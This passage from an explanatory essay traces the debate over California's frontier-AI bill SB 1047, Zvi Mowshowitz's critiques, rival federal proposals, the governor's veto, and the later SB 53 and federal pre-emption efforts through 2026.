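The Attorney General would enforce these duties through civil lawsuits. A court could order the laboratory to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It could also award damages and fine the laboratory up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. The bill would also protect employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who took evidence of violations to the Attorney General.

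An exemption did not protect a developer that had ignored a foreseeable risk. Under the bill's fairly narrow definition, a risk was foreseeable if a developer of a comparable model, NIST, the US AI Safety Institute, the Division or a testing body cited by those agencies had already identified it by the time of release.

The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed certificates, published summaries and anonymised incident reports, issued guidance and advised the Attorney General on possible violations, but it would have had no power to veto a model. By July 2026 it would also have had to publish guidance on which models were covered and which qualified for exemption. It would have charged developers fees to cover its costs.

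Some duties would apply to companies that rent out computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have to record the customer's identity, payment method, internet addresses and business purpose for using the cluster, and keep those records for seven years. It would also have to be able to shut the cluster down in an emergency. Operators and developers of covered models would have to publish uniform prices. Mowshowitz saw the appeal of this but worried that it might stop sellers from choosing their customers or making deals.

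The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but only if the legislature later funded it. Mowshowitz called CalCompute a terrible idea, since he saw no reason for the state to be involved, but mostly ignored it because he assumed it would be small.

### Where Mowshowitz thought the bill was weak

Mowshowitz concluded in February that SB 1047 was a good-faith effort that would help on balance and place little burden on anyone far from the frontier. Most of his complaints were that it was too weak.

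Mowshowitz disliked letting developers prove a model safe by showing that it scored below another model. Benchmarks measure only some abilities, and a developer can train for a low score as well as a high one. The February text required only lower scores for the comparison. The April text added the condition about general capability, which partly met his objection, though there is no agreed way to measure it. A developer could also base an exemption on another exempt model, so one mistaken exemption might have led to several more.

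Mowshowitz was surprised that a developer could still release a model after failing to show that it was safe. He thought such a model would probably be unprecedented, and he could not see which "reasonable safeguards" would make its release acceptable. He also thought the bill relied too much on listing particular harms and checking for them, because a more capable model might do something nobody had thought to test for.

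The shutdown duty covered only copies in the developer's custody or control, including those on rented computers. Mowshowitz recognised in May that, without this limit, developers could not lawfully have released weights, since they can't shut down other people's copies. But the limit also made the kill switch least effective after a leak or an open release, when the developer might need it most.

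Mowshowitz wrote of the bill's penalties in February, "If you want to ignore this law, you probably can." By May he had more reasons to think so: only the Attorney General could sue, good faith was a defence, and prosecutors bring just a few hundred perjury cases a year, mostly for blatant lies. He also thought the bill might protect developers, because a company that had followed the rules could point to them in court. The bill gave developers no formal immunity, since its duties came on top of those under other laws. But a jury could have taken a careful protocol as evidence of care, and the Division was supposed to draft model jury instructions that encouraged this.

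Mowshowitz was also uneasy about one state acting as if it were the federal government. He thought California could make the biggest companies comply for now, but presumably not once AI became actively dangerous.

### The Center for AI Policy's bill

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), published on 9 April, was a draft for congressional offices to use in whole or in part, and no member of Congress had sponsored it. It would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate.

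The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers. A system trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would start in the lowest tier and face no restrictions. In the second tier, which started at 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to register their training plans, test the system every month, and stop training if it scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks. A new model the size of Llama 3 70B would be in this tier, while one the size of the 8B would fall just below it. The third tier would cover systems that had dangerous capabilities or were close to the frontier, including the laboratory's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model if it performed as hoped. The agency would define the fourth tier within a year.

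A developer in the third tier would need separate permits for its hardware, for training, for possessing the weights and for deployment. Three officials chosen at random would score each application within 60 days, considering the applicant's safety plans and reputation. A laboratory that applied for the four permits one after another could wait up to 240 days. A refused applicant could appeal, first to a board and then to the courts.

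Mowshowitz thought this process guarded against the wrong mistake. Criminal courts allow repeated appeals because convicting an innocent person is the worst mistake, but here the worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous model. He also feared that officials would use their discretion to favour insiders, and could imagine them refusing a permit to Elon Musk. But he acknowledged that fixed rules would need to be much stricter to stop a laboratory determined to get around them.

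The bill would have required officials to weigh the benefits of open models fairly. Mowshowitz found that a model with open weights must fail five of the bill's eight criteria for deployment, because its developer can't monitor it, shut it down or stop people from modifying it. He concluded that open weights would have to be illegal in the third tier if officials took the criteria seriously.

Developers would also be liable for harm even without negligence, subject to some exceptions, and private citizens could sue them. Anyone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit would face 10 to 25 years in prison, while using a frontier model without asking for a permit would be only a misdemeanour. Mowshowitz disliked the incentive this created not to apply. In an emergency the president could suspend permits, seize weights or halt AI development for up to a year without Congress.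 Mowshowitz hated the idea of emergency powers, but thought a president must be able to stop an AI project that posed an imminent threat, and said he would welcome a better method.

He judged the bill forceful, flawed and thoughtful. He strongly supported its monitoring of hardware and training, its rising requirements and its criminal penalties for knowing defiance. He thought the 10^24 threshold was too low and that the liability rules probably went too far. He also asked an acquaintance who works in politics to read it, without sharing his own view. The acquaintance called it "a very good v1" but would have used an existing agency.

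### The senators' framework

Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower system in a U.S. Senate (2024) letter dated 16 April, the same day as the SB 1047 amendments. It would cover only models that used more than 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Developers would notify a federal body before training and get a licence before release. The licence would depend solely on safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. A low-risk model could get a licence for open release, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers.

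| | SB 1047, April text | Center for AI Policy | Four senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Developer claims an exemption or adopts a protocol | Permit, in the third tier | Notice to the overseer |
| Before release | Developer judges the remaining risk | Permit, in the third tier | Licence |
| Loss of control over AI | Partly, as crimes a model commits by itself | Yes | No |
| Penalties | Damages and fines | Damages, fines and prison | Not specified |

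The senators left open whether the overseer should be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a committee of several agencies or a new agency. They later chose Commerce in their own bill, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office.

The framework included much of what Mowshowitz had just endorsed in the Center's bill, such as hardware checks and requirements that begin at a threshold. Its threshold was a hundred times higher than the one he had found too low. But his objection to SB 1047's list of harms applies even more to a licence that covers only four harms. *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar criticism that May. It praised the framework but recommended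 that it also cover AI systems that escape control even when their users mean well.

Under either federal plan, an official would have to approve a model before the laboratory could release it, so a slow or hostile agency could hold back a harmless model. Under SB 1047, the laboratory would make the decision itself, and California might challenge it afterwards. This is quicker and leaves less room for favouritism, but it depends on the state being able to correct mistakes. A court could order the laboratory to shut down a model on its own servers. If the laboratory had wrongly certified the model as safe and published the weights, a shutdown order would not remove the copies that others had already downloaded.

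## The objections to SB 1047, the replies and the bill's fate

Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at Stanford's Hoover Institution, attacked SB 1047 the week Wiener introduced it. He wrote in *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024) that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", possibly throughout the United States. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the essay, and Mowshowitz answered it in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024). He pointed out that the bill would not ban any existing open model and compared Ball to the boy who cried wolf. He also complained that critics of every AI bill imagine officials enforcing it to the letter.

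Ball replied the next week in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024) that he knew no other practicable way to read a proposed law. He wrote that anyone who had tried to build an American nuclear plant knew that officials often do enforce the letter of the law, and that if they enforce it selectively, it matters a great deal who decides when. Courts can narrow a bad law, but the lawsuits can bankrupt a young company first. He conceded that he should have written "new open-source foundation models", since the bill seemed to leave derivative models alone.

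Mowshowitz and Ball also disagreed about precautions before training. Mowshowitz saw the safety determination as an escape clause, since a developer could also certify a model after training it. Ball quoted the duties that applied before training began, including a duty not to start training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Ball's argument was stronger, because this duty contradicted Mowshowitz's claim that nobody was forbidding anyone to train.

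The second wave of criticism came in late April, after a claim spread that the legislature was fast-tracking the bill. The claim was probably wrong, since the bill went to two policy committees and the California Senate Judiciary Committee had written a 38-page analysis for a hearing on 2 April. At least 35 people criticised the bill on X between 28 April and 5 May, most often because they thought it would hurt open source and small developers. Mowshowitz asked for objections and tried to answer all of them.

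### Open models and start-ups

Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI laboratory Answer.AI, sent the bill's authors his objections. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) argued that the creator of a general-purpose model can no more prevent harmful uses than the developer of a word processor can. He said that if the law made creators liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to build such tools. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called the bill an attack on innovation. Neil Chilson thought the performance test was anti-competitive, because a small company that matched the leaders cheaply would face the same compliance costs.

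Ball was more concerned about later years, when 2024-level performance would be cheap. He expected open models as good as GPT-4 to become common, and asked why anyone would mention Mistral, which he thought had fewer than 50 employees, together with Meta. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, an email that Cowen published in April, Ball (2024) added that developers would need ways to monitor users and cut them off. That could make it nearly impossible to release a frontier model's weights.

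Mowshowitz replied that training a model with 10^26 FLOP cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so anyone who could afford it could also afford the paperwork. Most companies would only use or adapt other people's models anyway. He told Chilson that the FLOP threshold was a stand-in for capability, and that a cheaper model with the same abilities needed the same checks. Some critics had misread the shutdown duty as applying to every downloaded copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* listed the claim that the bill literally banned open source among the "dumb" objections.

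But Mowshowitz conceded that small models might perform like a GPT-5 by 2027, and that the bill might then cover many more companies, perhaps none of which could honestly claim an exemption. He also accepted that the bill might one day cap the abilities of open models at some unknown level above GPT-4, while closed models with better safeguards went further. He thought this would be the right result if nobody could show that the open models were safe.

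Mowshowitz was right about how the bill would affect the companies and models of 2024, and Ball was right that its reach would grow. They mainly disagreed about whether a developer should be free to release a powerful model that it can't show to be safe. Howard wanted the state to regulate risky uses instead, in areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. That works for hospitals, which regulators can inspect, but Mowshowitz objected that once dangerous weights are online, the state can only punish misuse afterwards or monitor everyone's computers.

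### Liability for other people's training

The critics found a real flaw in the definition of a derivative model. Mowshowitz illustrated it with an imaginary Acme Corporation that downloads Meta's 400B model and trains it with another 10^27 FLOP to make Acme-5, a GPT-5-level model. Meta would be responsible for Acme-5 as a derivative of its model, even though Acme had used about 26 times as much computing power as Meta. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, pointed out that someone could do this to any open model, however harmless. Another critic argued that a developer couldn't safely publish even untrained weights. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation warning of "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training".

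Mowshowitz doubted that a court would ever accept such a result, but he agreed that the text needed fixing. He proposed that a model stop being derivative once the new developer's training passed

the lower of 0.25 × original training FLOP and 10^26 FLOP.

The 400B model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Acme would exceed it about a hundredfold and become responsible for its own model. The flat limit of 10^26 FLOP would matter only for original models that took more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

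Below the limit, the original developer would remain responsible. Nick Moran, another critic, compared this to banning the sale of blank books because a buyer might write something dangerous in one. He imagined a model with no knowledge of chemistry that someone fine-tunes on chemical weapons manuals. Mowshowitz replied that most of the work in making a book is the writing, whereas a cheap fine-tune relies on expensive work the original developer has already done. If a little extra training makes the model much more helpful than the manuals alone, he thought the original developer should be held responsible. This is a reasonable rule, though developers would have to foresee how strangers will fine-tune their models.

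### The $500 million test

Pope also worried that ordinary crime would add up. The FBI had put the losses from internet crime in 2023 at about $12.5 billion. If 5% of criminals used the best open model available, the damage from crimes involving it would be

0.05 × $12.5 billion = $625 million,

which is above the bill's $500 million line. The model might do nothing worse than write polite emails to which fraudsters attached malware, and the losses might have been just as large without it.

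Mowshowitz replied that the bill counted only particular kinds of damage, not fraud in general. He argued that its clause on other threats of "comparable severity" couldn't mean any $500 million of damage, because that would make the more specific clauses pointless. One reader was less confident, because the bill didn't define severity and a court might read it differently.

Pope's calculation measures how much crime involves the model, while the bill's test was how much harder the harm would have been to cause without a covered model. Ball's example was closer to the bill's text. He had GPT-4 write an email asking a wastewater plant's staff to reset their passwords, and a hacker could use such an email to attack critical infrastructure. But a hacker can get a convincing email in many other ways, so GPT-4's help alone would probably not have met the test either.

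Mowshowitz acknowledged another weakness in the comparison. As covered models spread, almost any complicated task would become harder without one, including running a criminal gang's payroll. His second main amendment would have compared a model with other covered models known to be safe, instead of with no covered model. Suppose Acme and a rival, Zenith, sell equally capable models and a criminal uses Zenith's. Under his rule, either both models have a hazardous capability or neither does, so neither company can use the other's model to argue that its own isn't hazardous. But someone would first have to establish which models were safe. He also suggested stating that the damage must be sudden and concentrated, adjusting the $500 million for inflation and perhaps waiving fees for small businesses.

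### Reasonable assurance

Jessica Taylor, another critic, didn't see how any developer could in good faith give reasonable assurance that its safety protocol would work. Users could reliably get around the safeguards of every leading model, and nobody knew how to prevent it. She thought the legislature would do better to drop the bill or openly ban the training of covered models. Ball had similarly argued in February that developers can roughly predict a model's benchmark scores before training, but not every specific ability it will have.

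Mowshowitz agreed that the task looked hard. He proposed testing closed models without their safeguards, as he wanted for open ones. By that standard, he thought he could already give reasonable assurance for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini. He thought developers who could not do so for a later model should change their plans. He admitted that this could limit the abilities of closed models too.

Auditors can promise reasonable assurance because their profession has long agreed on what evidence is enough. AI developers had no such agreement in 2024, so the standard was workable for models plainly too weak to be dangerous, but it was unclear how to apply it to anything stronger. This difficulty arose with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. Under SB 1047, a court might have had to decide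 whether those safeguards were enough.

John Pressman, who accepted that some regulation was coming, offered the most constructive alternative. He argued that criminals benefit from any widely used technology, so a fixed limit on harm may also limit how useful a model can be. He suggested weighing the extra benefit of a release against the extra harm, as he understood the Federal Trade Commission to do with other products. Mowshowitz liked the test but objected that the agency applies it after release, when published weights can't be recalled. He proposed that developers either show that a model lacks hazardous capabilities, or document them and pass a cost-benefit review before release. This would have filled a gap in the bill, which gave little weight to benefits. But someone would have had to conduct the review, and many of the bill's critics already feared giving officials that kind of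 discretion.

### Perjury

Ball wrote in February that a developer who wrongly certified a model as safe risked four years in jail. In April he asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had needed to guarantee, under the same threat, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. Brian Chau, who ran the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, claimed that the bill would make a paperwork mistake a felony.

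California's perjury law applies only to people who know that their statement is false, so a developer who made an honest mistake would not have committed perjury. Ball himself had wondered how an uncertain forecast could meet that test. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) later listed perjury among the provisions that opponents had misrepresented. Mowshowitz had also pointed out that perjury is rarely prosecuted. The best reply came from a reader, who said that a government looking for an excuse to punish someone can use a crime it normally ignores. Honest developers therefore still faced a small risk.

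### Amendments and veto

The state senate passed the bill on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1 according to Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*. In June, the *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (Chilson and Stout, 2024) asked Wiener to change the bill substantially or withdraw it. He made large changes over the summer, many of them in August at Anthropic's request. Mowshowitz went through the amended bill in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024).

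| Objection | Text of August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cheap models will reach the 2024 standard | No performance test; a covered model must cost over $100 million to train |
| A developer answers for unlimited retraining | Responsibility moves to anyone who spends $10 million or more on fine-tuning |
| Harmless tools could count | The model must "materially enable" the harm |
| Nobody can give reasonable assurance | Developers must take reasonable care |
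| Mistakes could bring perjury charges | No criminal penalties |

The fine-tuning rule used the idea behind Mowshowitz's first proposed amendment, with a limit in dollars as well as FLOP. The legislature did not adopt his second. The new text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, but covered models still did not count as other sources. One reader feared that this would outlaw any model that was good at finding security holes and easy to misuse, since an ordinary person can't write a computer virus.

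Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases, weighs costs against benefits, which is partly what Pressman wanted. The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division, leaving a nine-member board to issue guidance, and dropped the rule on uniform prices. Large fines could be imposed only after actual harm or an imminent threat. In return, developers would have to publish their safety protocols and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. Mowshowitz regretted the weaker enforcement but called the result "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who had nearly withdrawn his support over the board's earlier powers, said in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that he would sign the bill.

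Google, Meta and OpenAI still objected, arguing that the state should regulate harmful uses and not how companies develop models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). OpenAI also wanted the federal government to handle national security risks. Fortune (2024) listed Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, as opponents, while Elon Musk supported the bill, though he called it a "tough call". The Assembly passed the bill in late August by 48 votes to 16.

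Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. The bill's performance test had covered some of those smaller models until Wiener removed it after critics complained about the burden on start-ups. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, celebrated the veto and repeated the case for regulating applications. On the Lawfare podcast, the law professor Kevin Frazier said the bill had become "a litmus test" for membership of the AI safety community.

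### SB 53 and federal pre-emption

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. According to the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular safety standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with the risks.

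SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $10 million for a first serious violation involving a $100 million model. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, which removes most of the dispute over retrained models. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down.

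Ball called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. He had already favoured reporting requirements for frontier models in 2024. Winshell (2025) was more critical, reporting in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. Both descriptions fit, because SB 53 kept the disclosure that Mowshowitz had valued in the final SB 1047 but dropped the duty to take reasonable care.

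New York has since copied the law, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* found similar bills in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois. Republicans in Congress have tried to override such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove one attempt from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) predicted that California would be hit hardest because it has the most such laws. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue a state, but it can't repeal the state's laws.

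In 2024 Wiener told Mowshowitz that he would still welcome a good federal law that replaced his own. The closest proposal so far is the draft Great American AI Act, which the representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), to undergo audits twice a year. In exchange, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, which would presumably suspend SB 53. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that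 it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Congress had still not acted by September, when some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until it passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). No federal statute had displaced SB 53 by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democrats' victory in the November midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, but thinks the victory could lead to a federal standard.
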